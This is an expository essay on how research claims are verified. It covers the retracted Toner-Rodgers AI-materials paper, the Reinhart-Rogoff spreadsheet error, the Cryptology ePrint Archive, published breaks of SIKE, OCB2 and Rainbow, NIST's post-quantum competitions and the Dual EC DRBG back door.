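- Toner-Rodgers measured how closely the atomic structures of new materials resembled those of known ones, and put all types of material on one scale. A new alloy and a new polymer differ from their predecessors in such different ways that a common scale would need a sophisticated adjustment, which he did not describe.
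- He scored quality by how close a material's properties came to target values. Some properties vary by many powers of ten, so they could swamp the rest, and laboratories often care more about cost or durability, which are harder to score.

The blogger also noticed that the distribution of similarity scores looked much like one in a paper on drugs that Toner-Rodgers had cited. Such a distribution might make sense for drugs but was odd for a broad mixture of materials.

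None of these points proves fabrication. A secretive company could have an unusual laboratory, and a student could misuse a formula on real data. The blogger who inferred that the data were invented already knew of MIT's announcement, and acknowledged that the inference might be wrong. MIT has not disclosed the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law. Outsiders can see why specialists were suspicious, but they have to rely on MIT's judgment that the suspicions were justified.

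### Access to the data

| | Reinhart and Rogoff | Toner-Rodgers |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper or preprint | January 2010 | November 2024 |
| Outsiders obtained the data | 4 April 2013 | Never |
| Public refutation | 15 April 2013 | 16 May 2025 |
| Time from release to refutation | 3 years 3 months | Under 6 months |
| Who could verify the refutation | Anyone with the spreadsheet | Only MIT |

The times measure different things. In 2010 John Irons and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, another think tank, criticised the 90% threshold and pointed out that the American figures came from the years of demobilisation after the war. They could question what the averages meant, but without the spreadsheet they could not see that five countries were missing. Once Herndon had the spreadsheet, he and his professors needed eleven days.

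In *Debt and growth*, a statement on Reinhart's website, Reinhart and Rogoff call the claims that they had not shared their data "slanderous". They did send Herndon the file when he asked, but checking an average requires the calculation as well as the numbers. Herndon and colleagues concluded that economists should publish code that reproduces their results, rather than keep them in a working spreadsheet, and promised to post their own code.

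Wide readership was no substitute for checking the work. By April 2013 a Google Scholar search found more than 500 works that mentioned Reinhart and Rogoff's paper, but people can cite an average without recalculating it. Those who already wanted to cut spending had no reason to recalculate it, and their opponents could argue about causation instead. Herndon did so because he was a student with an exercise to complete. The blogger who later listed the faults in Toner-Rodgers's paper had seen the press coverage months earlier but had not opened the paper, because it seemed unsurprising that AI would make researchers more productive.

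Praise from eminent economists did not help either. Acemoglu and Autor could judge whether the questions were interesting and the statistics suitable, but the paper's weak points were in what it said about alloys, polymers and how industrial laboratories work. Most people who knew those subjects did not read economics preprints. The BS Detector argues that comments on arXiv might have put them in touch with economists sooner, and that referees at an economics journal might well have let the paper through. Comments could have spread the doubts but not settled them, because Toner-Rodgers had not named the company or released its data. Economics journals often exempt confidential data from their sharing rules, so a referee may be no more able to check the data than a blog reader. An editor could at least ask the company to confirm that the experiment took place.

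Corrections also reach fewer people than the original claims. In July 2026, Rogoff's page for the 2010 paper still had the original abstract, with its 90% threshold. In January 2026, eight months after MIT's statement, a trade magazine article, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), reported that researchers using AI were discovering 44% more materials. The article credits the number to a research firm, Cypris, and does not mention Toner-Rodgers, but the number matches his exactly.

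## The ePrint archive and three fast refutations

Cryptographers publish their schemes in full, so a colleague who wants to attack one seldom has to ask for anything, whereas Herndon could not check Reinhart and Rogoff's averages until they sent him their spreadsheet. If the attack works, the attacker usually posts it as a new paper on the Cryptology ePrint Archive. In 2022 one such paper broke SIKE, a scheme that the US government was considering as a standard. In 2024 readers took eight days to find the mistake in a quantum algorithm that would have undermined much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The third refutation, of an encryption method called OCB2, was fast once it started, but OCB2 had a published proof of security and was in use for almost 14 years before anyone showed that it was insecure.

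### An archive with minimal screening

ePrint grew out of the Theory of Cryptography Library, which the theorist Oded Goldreich started at MIT in 1996. Its policy, reprinted in the Weizmann Institute's *The history of the Theory of Cryptography Library*, was to accept every paper on the subject that might interest subscribers, and to screen papers by reading the abstract. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee later ran the library from San Diego. In IACR's *Cryptography Preprint Servers*, a notice from before ePrint opened, the association promised a successor with "almost automatic operation". ePrint absorbed the library in 2001.

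The rules in IACR's *Cryptology ePrint Archive* (2000) were nearly as permissive. An editor approved each new paper after confirming that it was research in cryptology, but nobody refereed it for quality or correctness. Authors could update a paper at any time, or remove it if they found a mistake, but the archive always kept the title and abstract. For example, dblp's *IACR Cryptology ePrint Archive, Volume 2000* still lists the third paper of 2000 under its old number, with "(Withdrawn)" before the title, so anyone who follows a citation to it can see that it was withdrawn.

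The Cryptology ePrint Archive numbers its papers separately each year. Its *Listing for 1990s* ends at number 24 of 1999, and its *Listing for 2001* ends at number 113. By early April 2026, its *Listing for 2020s* had reached number 648 for that year, or almost seven papers a day.

Even light screening causes arguments. On Twitter, Bernstein (2016), a well-known designer and breaker of cryptographic schemes, accused the editors of censorship for reasons "totally out of whack with posted rules". Anna Lysyanskaya, another cryptographer, defended them, saying that 95% of submissions got in and that a submission only had to look like a research paper.

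AI has made that test much less useful. In October 2025, the IACR board heard that editors had rejected half of the latest round of submissions because AI had produced them, and that such papers were getting harder to recognise at a glance (IACR 2025). Board members discussed making authors disclose substantial AI use, asking established researchers to endorse newcomers, and opening a separate section for AI-generated papers. They did not adopt a policy at the meeting, but agreed that any policy should hold human authors responsible for their papers. They also thought rules about a paper's quality would be easier to enforce than rules about its origin, because editors can rarely prove that AI wrote a paper. Enforcing quality would bring editors closer to refereeing, which ePrint has always avoided.

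In April 2025, after a group submitted a paper under a collective name, the board ruled unanimously that authors must be identifiable human individuals and that the first page must list them all (IACR, 2025). The rule excludes papers signed only with a collective name such as D. H. J. Polymath. The board also advised the editors to contact whoever wrote the older papers that broke the rule, and to withdraw any paper whose authors did not add their names.

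### Replies in the form of papers

ePrint once had a discussion forum with a board for each year's papers. The Cryptology ePrint Archive closed it to new posts in September 2018. By then readers had written only 243 posts, in 124 threads, about the papers of 14 years, and just two of those posts concerned papers from 2017.

Cryptographers with a serious objection tend to write a paper rather than a comment. The 2026 listing includes "Cryptanalysis of the Lightweight Stream Cipher RRSC" and "Cryptanalysis of four arbitrated quantum signature schemes", each with its own number and authors. Unlike a comment, such a paper can later appear at a conference, and others can cite it. But a reader who opens the original paper may not learn of the reply. ePrint lets authors add a note on a paper's later history, but this helps only if they are willing to report problems with their own work.

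ePrint and the conferences depend on each other. IACR (2014) encouraged authors to post every submission as soon as practically possible, since this gives them a public priority date. Its main conferences require anonymous submissions, yet authors may post the same work on ePrint under their names. The guidelines explain that anonymity protects referees who don't want to know who wrote a paper, and those referees can simply avoid looking it up.

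This arrangement leaves many results with two versions. Smart observed in his 2013 reform plan, *A More Detailed Strawman for Proceedings of the IACR*, that cryptographers nearly always refer to the full version on ePrint, while the official publication is a conference paper of 14 to 20 pages. He wanted referees to review the full version. He also reported that people who sit on many committees find that 25 to 30% of the papers they receive have already been reviewed for an earlier conference, often by different referees, so the reviewing has to start again.

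In 2022, IACR members approved a partial remedy, the journal *IACR Communications in Cryptology*. Under its proposal, the journal would accept sound papers without ranking them for a fixed number of slots. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, at least three editorial board members normally review each paper, and authors can expect a decision on papers of up to 20 pages within three months of one of the four yearly deadlines. The journal does not count an ePrint paper as prior publication or require authors to travel to a conference to present their work.

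### What SIKE made public

SIKE lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers. On 5 July 2022, NIST, the US standards agency, advanced it to the fourth round of its selection process. SIKE is based on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH), which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation, such as y² = x³ + x, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that preserves addition. One can specify it by its kernel, the group of points it sends to zero. The degree of an isogeny in SIDH is the number of points in its kernel.

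*An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman* (2022), a seminar talk by Wouter Castryck, describes the exchange in terms of the groups Alice and Bob choose. Both start from the same public curve, E. Alice picks a secret group of points, A, and computes the isogeny with kernel A, which takes her to a new curve, E/A. Bob does the same with his own group, B, and reaches E/B. They swap the new curves, and each applies their own secret to the other's curve. Both arrive at essentially the same curve, E/(A + B), and use it to make the key.

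However, Alice's group consists of points on E, and she now has to work on Bob's curve. She needs to know where Bob's isogeny sends her points, but she can't tell him which ones they are. Every point she might have chosen can be built from two standard points, P and Q, so Bob publishes the images of those two. If her secret point is P + 5Q, she adds five times Bob's image of Q to his image of P.

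An eavesdropper also sees those images, and knows the degree of Bob's isogeny because the scheme fixes it. *MCSI* (2026), which proposes a different isogeny scheme, says these two pieces of information made the break possible.

Researchers had been uneasy about the extra points for years. In 2016 Galbraith, Petit, Shani and Ti showed that someone who sent Bob manipulated points could gradually learn a key he reused, although SIKE included a defence against this. *Improved torsion point attacks on SIDH variants* (2020) used the points to attack versions of SIDH with unusual parameters. Neither attack broke SIKE, and many specialists expected that none would. In February 2022 *Faulty isogenies* referred readers to a "compelling argument" that attacks of this kind were unlikely ever to weaken SIKE.

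The best general attacks ignored the points and searched for the secret isogeny. In their EUROCRYPT slides, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) put that search at about the fourth root of p steps on an ordinary computer, where p is the large prime that sets the size of the scheme. For SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed to NIST, p has 434 binary digits and its fourth root is about 2¹⁰⁸, or more than 3 × 10³². At a billion steps a second, the search would take about 10¹⁶ years.

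### How the attack works

Bob's secret isogeny in SIKEp434 is a chain of 137 small isogenies, each of degree 3. At nearly every step he can go in three directions, so there are roughly 3¹³⁷ possible chains, a number with 66 digits. An attacker who could test a small part of the chain at a time would need only a few hundred tests. Castryck and Thomas Decru, both at KU Leuven in Belgium, found such a test in a theorem from Ernst Kani's 1997 paper on counting a certain type of curve.

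In outline, the attacker does the following:

1. Guess the first few steps of Bob's chain. This gives a candidate for the curve he had reached by then.
2. If the guess is right, the rest of the chain leads from the candidate to Bob's public curve, and its degree is known. Suppose it is 3ᵇ. Construct another isogeny from the candidate with degree 2ᵃ − 3ᵇ, so that the two degrees add up to a power of 2.
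3. Pair the curve at the end of this new isogeny with Bob's public curve. The pair forms a two-dimensional object, a surface. Use the published images of P and Q to define an isogeny from this surface to another one.
4. Compute that isogeny as a series of small steps. By Kani's theorem, a correct guess leads to a surface that splits into two elliptic curves. A wrong guess almost always leads to one that doesn't.
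5. Keep the guess that passed and test the next step of the chain in the same way.

*POKEx* (2026), a later study of SIDH-like schemes, describes Kani's result as the attack's "verification tool". The second step is the hardest, because nobody knows a quick way to construct an isogeny of a prescribed degree for a typical curve. SIKE always started from the same special curve, whose symmetries make the construction easy. SIKE's designers had chosen that curve for convenience, and the choice had seemed harmless.

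Castryck and Decru posted their paper and code on 30 July 2022, 25 days after SIKE entered the fourth round. The running times below, all on a single processor core, include the figures in 小貫 (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, a talk that Hiroshi Onuki of the University of Tokyo gave five days later:

| Version | Intended security level | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's smaller challenge | Practice target | 4 minutes |
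| Microsoft's larger challenge | Practice target | 6 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving the larger challenge.

### Checking and extending the break

Readers could check that the attack worked by running the code, without understanding Kani's theorem. Someone using the name Doge Protocol told NIST's discussion list about the paper on the day it appeared (*Key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). Two days later Sutherland, the number theorist from Polymath8, prepared a demonstration that solved Microsoft's larger challenge in under five minutes (*Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, 2022). The original code needed Magma, a commercial program, so Giacomo Pope and others rewrote it for the free system SageMath. Pope described the result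 on 8 August (*Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, 2022).

SIKE's designers soon acknowledged that it was insecure. One possible repair remained, which was to start from a curve without the helpful symmetries. Castryck and Decru's attack would still beat the old search in that case, but it would no longer run in polynomial time. Two further papers closed this gap within weeks:

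| Date | Work | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2022 | Castryck and Decru | Fast attack from SIKE's special starting curve |
| August 2022 | Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale | A more direct attack from any starting curve, slower than polynomial time |
| August 2022 | Damien Robert | Polynomial-time attack from any starting curve |
| September 2022 | Rémy Oudompheng and Pope | Account of the free implementation, with faster formulas |
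| April 2023 | EUROCRYPT | Formal publication of the three attacks |

*A Note on Reimplementing the Castryck-Decru Attack and Lessons Learned for SageMath* (Oudompheng and Pope, 2022) also describes workarounds for gaps in the free software. In his 2022 invited talk, *Efficient key recovery attacks on SIDH*, Castryck credited Maino and Martindale, Oudompheng, Christophe Petit and Benjamin Wesolowski with a shortcut that reads off the rest of Bob's key after one correct guess, instead of testing every step. The last ePrint revision of *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022), from May 2023, gives the time for SIKEp434 as about ten minutes.

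EUROCRYPT's referees therefore reviewed attacks that other people had already run and improved. Acceptance gave the attackers formal credit and the field a tidier record, but nobody had waited for it before deciding whether SIKE was safe.

Work on isogeny-based cryptography continued after the break. Onuki's slides distinguish the plain problem of finding an isogeny between two curves, which remained unbroken, from the version with extra points, which had been broken. CSIDH, a related scheme that never published such points, survived. Some researchers tried to rescue SIDH by disguising the points, while others used Kani's theorem to build new schemes. In April 2026, an ePrint paper by Robert, who had completed the break, introduced a new isogeny key exchange called MIKE.

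### Eight days in April

Most of the other leading post-quantum schemes rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted "Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems" to ePrint. He claimed a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE), the problem that much lattice cryptography is based on.

The LWE problem is to solve equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. Suppose we use remainders on division by 97 and the secret numbers are x = 10 and y = 20. Then 2x + 3y is 80 and 5x + 7y is 93, but the published values are 81 and 92. To eliminate x, we multiply the first equation by 5 and the second by 2, then subtract. This gives y = 405 − 184 = 221, which leaves remainder 27 instead of 20, so two errors of size 1 have become an error of 7. With hundreds of unknowns, elimination magnifies the errors until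 the answer is useless.

Chen's algorithm was supposed to convert the equations into quantum states and extract new equations without errors, which elimination could then solve. It needed the errors to be very small compared with the modulus (97 in the example). Chen pointed out that because of this requirement, the algorithm didn't work against Kyber, the encryption scheme that NIST had chosen to standardise. But it covered other parameters that cryptographers considered safe, including some used to compute on encrypted data. By an earlier theorem of Oded Regev, it would also have solved approximate versions of standard lattice problems for every lattice. If Chen was right, Kyber's security margin was much smaller than cryptographers had thought, and someone might improve the algorithm enough to break Kyber.

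No quantum computer was large enough to run Chen's algorithm, so nobody could test the claim that way, as people had with the attack on SIKE. Readers had to follow the argument, and few of them knew both lattices and quantum algorithms well. Specialists in each subject compared their findings online, while bloggers explained to everyone else what would happen if the algorithm worked. Chen had divided the algorithm into numbered steps and written out the quantum state each should produce, so people could check one step without having settled the others.

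On 18 April Hongxun Wu, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Thomas Vidick, an expert in quantum computing, independently told Chen about an error in step 9. Chen added a notice to the paper the same day, thanking them both and saying that the step contained "a bug, which I don't know how to fix" and that the main claim no longer held. He left the rest of the paper in place, hoping that some of its techniques would be useful elsewhere.

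Deolalikar's readers had worked about as fast in 2010, but he never made such a concession. Chen's error was in a specific calculation, which made it hard to dispute, but he could still have promised a repair and left readers uncertain for months. Because he put the notice in the paper, anyone who downloads the current version sees it before the claim. But a wrong lattice paper with a less striking conclusion could probably have stayed uncorrected on ePrint for much longer.

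### The proof behind OCB2

OCB2 had stronger credentials than either. Phillip Rogaway, a leading researcher on encryption methods, presented it in 2004 at ASIACRYPT, another IACR conference, with a proof that it was secure if the block cipher inside it was. The International Organization for Standardization included it in a 2009 standard. In October 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu of the Japanese company NEC posted a paper to ePrint showing how to forge messages with almost no work.

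OCB2 provides authenticated encryption, which hides a message and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. It uses a block cipher E, which scrambles 128 bits at a time under a secret key. For each message, OCB2 derives a secret value L and masks the blocks with multiples of L, using the operation ⊕. This operation compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so combining with the same string twice cancels out. To combine two multiples of L, apply ⊕ to the multipliers in binary. For example, 6 is 110 and 2 is 010, which combine to give 100, or 4, so 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L.

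The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message of two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, where M₁ is the number 128 written as a block. Call that block n. OCB2 masks the last block of a message differently from the others:

| Quantity | OCB2's formula |
|---|---|
| First encrypted block | C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ n) |
| Second and last encrypted block | C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ n) |

In the second formula, n appears because OCB2 mixes in the length of the last block, which is 128 bits. The attacker sends the receiver a forged message with one encrypted block, C₁ ⊕ n. Since it is the only block, the receiver treats it as the last one and unmasks it with E(2L ⊕ n), which equals C₁ ⊕ 2L by the first formula. The decrypted block is therefore 2L ⊕ n. The correct tag for a one-block message is E(6L ⊕ the decrypted block), which is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ n), or E(4L ⊕ n). By the second formula, this equals M₂ ⊕ C₂. The attacker knows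 both M₂ and C₂, so they can supply a valid tag without knowing the key or L.

This doesn't weaken the block cipher. Rogaway's proof used a general theorem about two types of masking, one that masks only the input of E and one that masks both input and output. The theorem is sound, but it holds only if no mask is used for both types. OCB2 did not meet this condition, and the forgery uses 2L in both ways, first for an ordinary block and then for a last block.

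Once the first attack was public, others followed within weeks. Bertram Poettering showed that an attacker could also break the secrecy of messages, and Tetsu Iwata extended this to recovering their full contents. The four researchers combined their work in a paper that won best paper at CRYPTO 2019, and the standards body later removed OCB2 from its standard. Rogaway's earlier and later versions, OCB1 and OCB3, handle the masks differently and are not vulnerable to these attacks.

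OCB2's weakness was far easier to verify than SIKE's. The forgery takes a few lines of algebra, which a student could check in an afternoon. The flaw still went unnoticed for almost 14 years, perhaps because OCB2 had a security proof, which made it look like a poorer target than schemes whose security is only conjectured.

### Why an attack helps a career

Cryptographers reward attacks partly because they have no other way to learn whether many of their assumptions are true. Nobody has proved that LWE is hard, or that any practical public-key scheme is secure without assuming something similar. Their main evidence is that capable people have tried to break these schemes and failed, and that evidence would be weak if people had no reward for trying.

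In cryptography, an attack also counts as an original result, and someone who breaks a famous scheme can become better known than its designers. Castryck and Decru won the best paper award at EUROCRYPT 2023 for their attack on SIKE, and their use of two-dimensional isogenies opened a line of research that continued after SIKE was abandoned. In economics, Herndon became widely known for refuting Reinhart and Rogoff, but most published replications get much less attention than the papers they test.

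The rewards for checking claims and attacking schemes are uneven, though. Wu and Vidick prevented a false claim from misdirecting the field and were thanked in one sentence of someone else's paper. A researcher who spends a year attacking a scheme without success may have nothing to publish, even though users of the scheme want evidence that such attacks fail. Attackers also have reason to prefer prominent targets. SIKE had reached the fourth round of a public competition and carried prize money, while many of the papers posted to ePrint each day describe schemes that no expert will ever try to break.

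### Proofs that few people read

In 2004 Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes posted "Another Look at 'Provable Security'" to ePrint. They argued that cryptographers spent too little time reading published proofs and overestimated what the proofs established. The *Journal of Cryptology* published the paper in 2007, the year Koblitz wrote on the subject for a wider mathematical audience. One of the paper's examples was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption that Bellare and Rogaway published with a proof in 1994. OAEP had entered industry standards before Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof about seven years later. Other researchers soon supplied a new proof for OAEP's main use, with the RSA cipher, so the mistake did little practical harm.

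Goldreich, the founder of ePrint's predecessor, answered Koblitz and Menezes in 2006 with an essay accusing them of misunderstanding theoretical cryptography. A proof states which assumptions a scheme needs, which makes the scheme easier to examine. It can also help an attacker, since Rogaway's own paper stated the condition that OCB2 violated. But stating a condition does little for users if nobody checks that the scheme meets it. OCB2 supports Koblitz and Menezes on this point more strongly than OAEP does, because OCB2 itself failed along with its proof. Still, a handful of famous mistakes can't show how many other published proofs are wrong.

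Conference reviewing leaves little time for careful reading. Members of the CRYPTO 2025 committee complained that some papers were too long to check thoroughly before the deadline. At a strategy meeting in May 2025, the board of IACR (2025) disagreed about whether conferences should demand full verification or move quickly and leave deeper checks to journals. EUROCRYPT had just accepted a record 123 papers. Bart Preneel, a board member, argued for publishing only the part of each paper that fits the page limit and has been refereed. Readers would then know which proofs referees had checked, though they would probably still go to ePrint for the rest.

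## Open competitions for cryptographic standards

Conference referees have a few weeks to check a cryptographic scheme. After that, its flaws may go unnoticed unless somebody chooses to attack it. A standards agency can't leave this to chance when millions of people will use the result, so it may hold an open competition. Cryptographers submit rival designs, and for several years anyone may try to break them under published rules. The US agency NIST has used this process to choose the AES cipher, the SHA-3 hash function and the first general-purpose standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

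### How a competition works

NIST starts with a call for proposals, which sets out what a scheme must do, how secure it must be and how NIST will compare the entries. Designers submit a complete specification, working code, a statement about patents, and test values that other programmers can use to check their own versions. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST applied these rules to 50 submissions in 2023. At the entry stage, the staff checked only that each package was complete, without considering security or even known attacks, and accepted 40.

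NIST then posts everything online and waits for attacks. Anyone can file an official comment on a candidate. According to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, NIST posts all relevant comments in full and forwards those written by subscribers of its public mailing list to that list. The designers present their work at conferences, where they meet the people trying to break it. After a year or more, NIST eliminates some candidates and publishes a report giving its reasons for keeping the rest. The remaining teams may make small changes, called tweaks, before the next round.

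The call also has to define what counts as failure. For signatures, NIST requires that an attacker who can obtain valid signatures on any messages they choose still can't sign a new message. In the post-quantum competition, it also required that any successful attack take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key, which it estimated at 2¹⁴³ elementary logic operations (gates).

### AES and SHA-3

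By the late 1990s, computers were fast enough to try every 56-bit key of DES, the old US standard cipher. NIST announced a competition to replace it in January 1997 and accepted 15 candidates the following year. At the first conference, cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, while its designers were presenting it. NIST narrowed the candidates to five in 1999 and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It published the cipher as AES in November 2001.

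The SHA-3 competition followed attacks on older hash functions. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In 2004 and 2005, Wang Xiaoyun and her colleagues found such pairs for the widely used MD5 and a theoretical attack on SHA-1. NIST announced the competition in 2007. Bernstein's *Cryptographic competitions* reports that NIST received 64 submissions from 200 cryptographers. NIST accepted 51, narrowed them to 14 and then five, and chose Keccak in October 2012.

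Cryptographers also learned from both competitions how to build and attack such schemes. Bernstein reports that the AES competition is generally believed to have greatly increased confidence in some block ciphers.

### From 82 submissions to five selections

A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most websites use to agree on keys and sign data. NIST received 82 proposed replacements in November 2017 and accepted 69 on 20 December. Lorenz Panny, then a doctoral student, broke one called Guess Again within about a day. Within three weeks, researchers had demonstrated attacks on about ten. Some attacks from the first round were remarkably fast:

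| Scheme | Attackers | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| SRTPI | Yang, Bernstein and Lange | Faster than the legitimate user |
| WalnutDSA | Beullens and Blackburn | Forged a signature in under a second |
| Edon-K | Lequesne and Tillich | Recovered the secret in under a minute |
| DAGS | Barelli and Couvreur | 20 minutes |
| RaCoSS | Hülsing, Bernstein, Panny and Lange | Overnight, then faster |

In January 2019 NIST moved 26 candidates to the second round, some of them mergers of earlier ones. In July 2020 it named seven finalists and eight alternates that needed more study. In July 2022 it selected Kyber for agreeing on keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It kept four more candidates for a fourth round, including SIKE, which Castryck and Decru broke later that month.

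NIST published standards for Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+ in August 2024. In March 2025 it added HQC as a backup for Kyber, because HQC relies on error-correcting codes and would probably remain secure if someone found a way to break lattice-based schemes like Kyber. Falcon's standard was still a draft in August 2026, according to Encryption Consulting (2026).

### How many candidates failed

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, recorded which of the 69 original schemes researchers had broken by November 2023:

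| Group | Schemes | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round candidates | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, kept by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

By the end of the first round, 21 schemes, or 30%, had been broken. This is close to the rate in the AES competition, where Bernstein puts a candidate's chance of being publicly broken within a year at about a third. Designers withdrew five post-quantum schemes during the first round (Edon-K, HK17, RankSign, RVB and SRTPI). All five are among the 21, so counting withdrawals as failures does not change the totals.

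These figures refer to the smallest version of each scheme as submitted in 2017, so Picnic counts as broken even though its team repaired it after an attack and NIST kept the repaired version. The breaks vary in severity. For 20 of the 33 schemes, researchers demonstrated an attack or described one that takes almost no time. For the other 13, they estimated that an attack would take between 2³⁵ operations and a number nobody could perform in practice. EMBLEM counts as broken only because the estimate was a factor of 2⁷ below the required level, and other assumptions about the attack could reverse that.

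Bernstein pays most attention to the last two rows of the table, where the schemes NIST kept did worse than those it dropped. NIST kept ten of the twelve schemes that later failed. If it had drawn 28 of the 48 schemes at random, it would have kept seven of them on average. He calculates that a random draw had less than a 1% chance of producing such a result. However, his figure is the chance that at least ten of the chosen schemes fail and that no more than twelve fail overall. Given that twelve schemes failed, a random draw would include ten or more of them about 4% of the time.

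The failures also weren't independent. One improved algorithm broke four of the ten schemes and another attack broke two closely related ones, so the ten failures came from six lines of attack. Bernstein acknowledges the correlation and suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be less secure, but also that researchers may have attacked some schemes more intensively because NIST had kept them. The second possibility makes the 10% rate for dropped schemes hard to interpret, since some may have survived only because attackers lost interest.

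### Rainbow and the lost weekend

By early 2022 Rainbow was one of three signature finalists. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had proposed it in 2005, and it was one of the most studied schemes of its kind. In February Ward Beullens of IBM Research posted an attack that recovers the secret key of its smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

Rainbow's public key is a list of quadratic formulas. To sign a message, one turns it into a list of target values and finds inputs that make the formulas produce them. Anyone can check a signature by putting the inputs into the formulas. Finding the inputs is hard unless one knows the secret structure, which Rainbow takes from an older scheme called Oil and Vinegar. Here is a tiny version that uses remainders on division by 7, with oil variables a and b and vinegar variables u and v:

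- ua + vb + uv = 3
- va + ub + u² = 5

Neither formula multiplies two oil variables together, so if the signer picks u = 1 and v = 2, the equations become linear, a + 2b = 1 and 2a + b = 4. Their solution is a = 0 and b = 4. The public key mixes the four variables so that outsiders can't tell oil from vinegar. Rainbow stacks two layers of this structure to make keys and signatures smaller.

In the version Beullens attacked, the public key has 64 formulas in 96 variables. Part of the secret is a 32-dimensional set of inputs, all of which make every formula zero. Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, finds one of them as follows:

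1. Pick a random input x. For any other input y, compute how much the output for x + y differs from the sum of the outputs for x and y. This difference is linear in y.
2. Because of the two layers, the difference maps the secret set into another 32-dimensional space. With about one choice of x in 15, it sends some non-zero member of the secret set to zero.
3. Assume this has happened. Setting the difference to zero gives 64 linear equations, which leave about 32 unknowns instead of 96. Solve the quadratic formulas for those, which takes 3 hours and 32 minutes.
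4. If there is no solution, try another x. Once there is one, use it to remove a layer of Rainbow. An attack from 1998 quickly solves what remains.

The Rainbow team had enlarged the parameters for the third round, so breaking the finalist would take longer than the reported weekend. Beullens estimated that attacking its smallest version would take 2⁸ times as long, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. That is still far too fast for a signature scheme, and an attacker could share the work among many computers. Larger parameters might have restored security, but they would have made Rainbow less efficient than plain Oil and Vinegar, an older and simpler scheme that appears immune to these attacks.

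Rainbow had been public for 17 years, but researchers had not studied it steadily. They attacked it and its predecessors until about 2008, then seemed to reach a plateau, and returned to it in earnest only when it entered the NIST competition. Other teams improved two older attacks during the second round, and Beullens cut Rainbow's estimated security by a factor of 2²⁰ in the third. The weekend attack needed one new observation, which Beullens calls simple, and existing solving methods. So a scheme's age is weak evidence of its safety unless one also knows how many capable people have tried to break it, and how recently.

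NIST learned of the flaw in Rainbow in time to leave it out of its July 2022 selections, a month before Beullens presented the formally published attack at CRYPTO. SIKE had also been public for years, but researchers broke it only after those selections. If NIST had chosen SIKE as a standard that July, it would have had to withdraw it within weeks.

### The signature competition in late 2026

With Rainbow gone, two of the three signature schemes NIST had selected relied on lattices. NIST therefore called for more, and this second competition is still running. Of the 40 candidates it accepted in 2023, 14 reached the second round in October 2024. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), from 14 May, lists nine for the third:

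| What the scheme relies on | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Oil and Vinegar | MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA, UOV |
| Proving knowledge of a secret without revealing it | FAEST, MQOM, SDitH |
| Lattices | HAWK |
| Isogenies, as in SIKE | SQIsign |

NIST dropped CROSS, LESS, Mirath, PERK and RYDE. It expects the third round to take about two years, with a conference in mid-2027, so new standards are unlikely before 2028. In a reply to the announcement, John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson quoted a passage in which NIST says the Oil and Vinegar schemes need a further round. NIST also wants a better understanding of the assumptions behind HAWK and SQIsign. In another reply, the cryptographer Daniel Apon expected outside researchers to do that work and NIST to judge the results. NIST doesn't pay these researchers, so it depends on them finding the problems interesting enough to spend two years on.

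### A standard without a competition

NIST has also adopted standards without a competition, and one of them, Dual EC DRBG, probably contained a back door. NIST published it in 2006 as one of four approved random number generators. Computers use such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys.

Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. The generator adds Q to itself s times to get the point sQ, and outputs all but 16 bits of that point's first coordinate. It then computes sP in the same way and uses its first coordinate as the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. They could recover sQ from the output by trying at most 65,536 values for the missing bits. Multiplying sQ by d would then give them sP, which contains the next secret number, and they could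 predict everything the generator produced from then on.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at CRYPTO in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and nobody outside could prove that anyone did. The standard gave no verifiable account of how its designers had chosen the points. NIST kept the generator, and the company RSA continued to use it by default in one of its security products.

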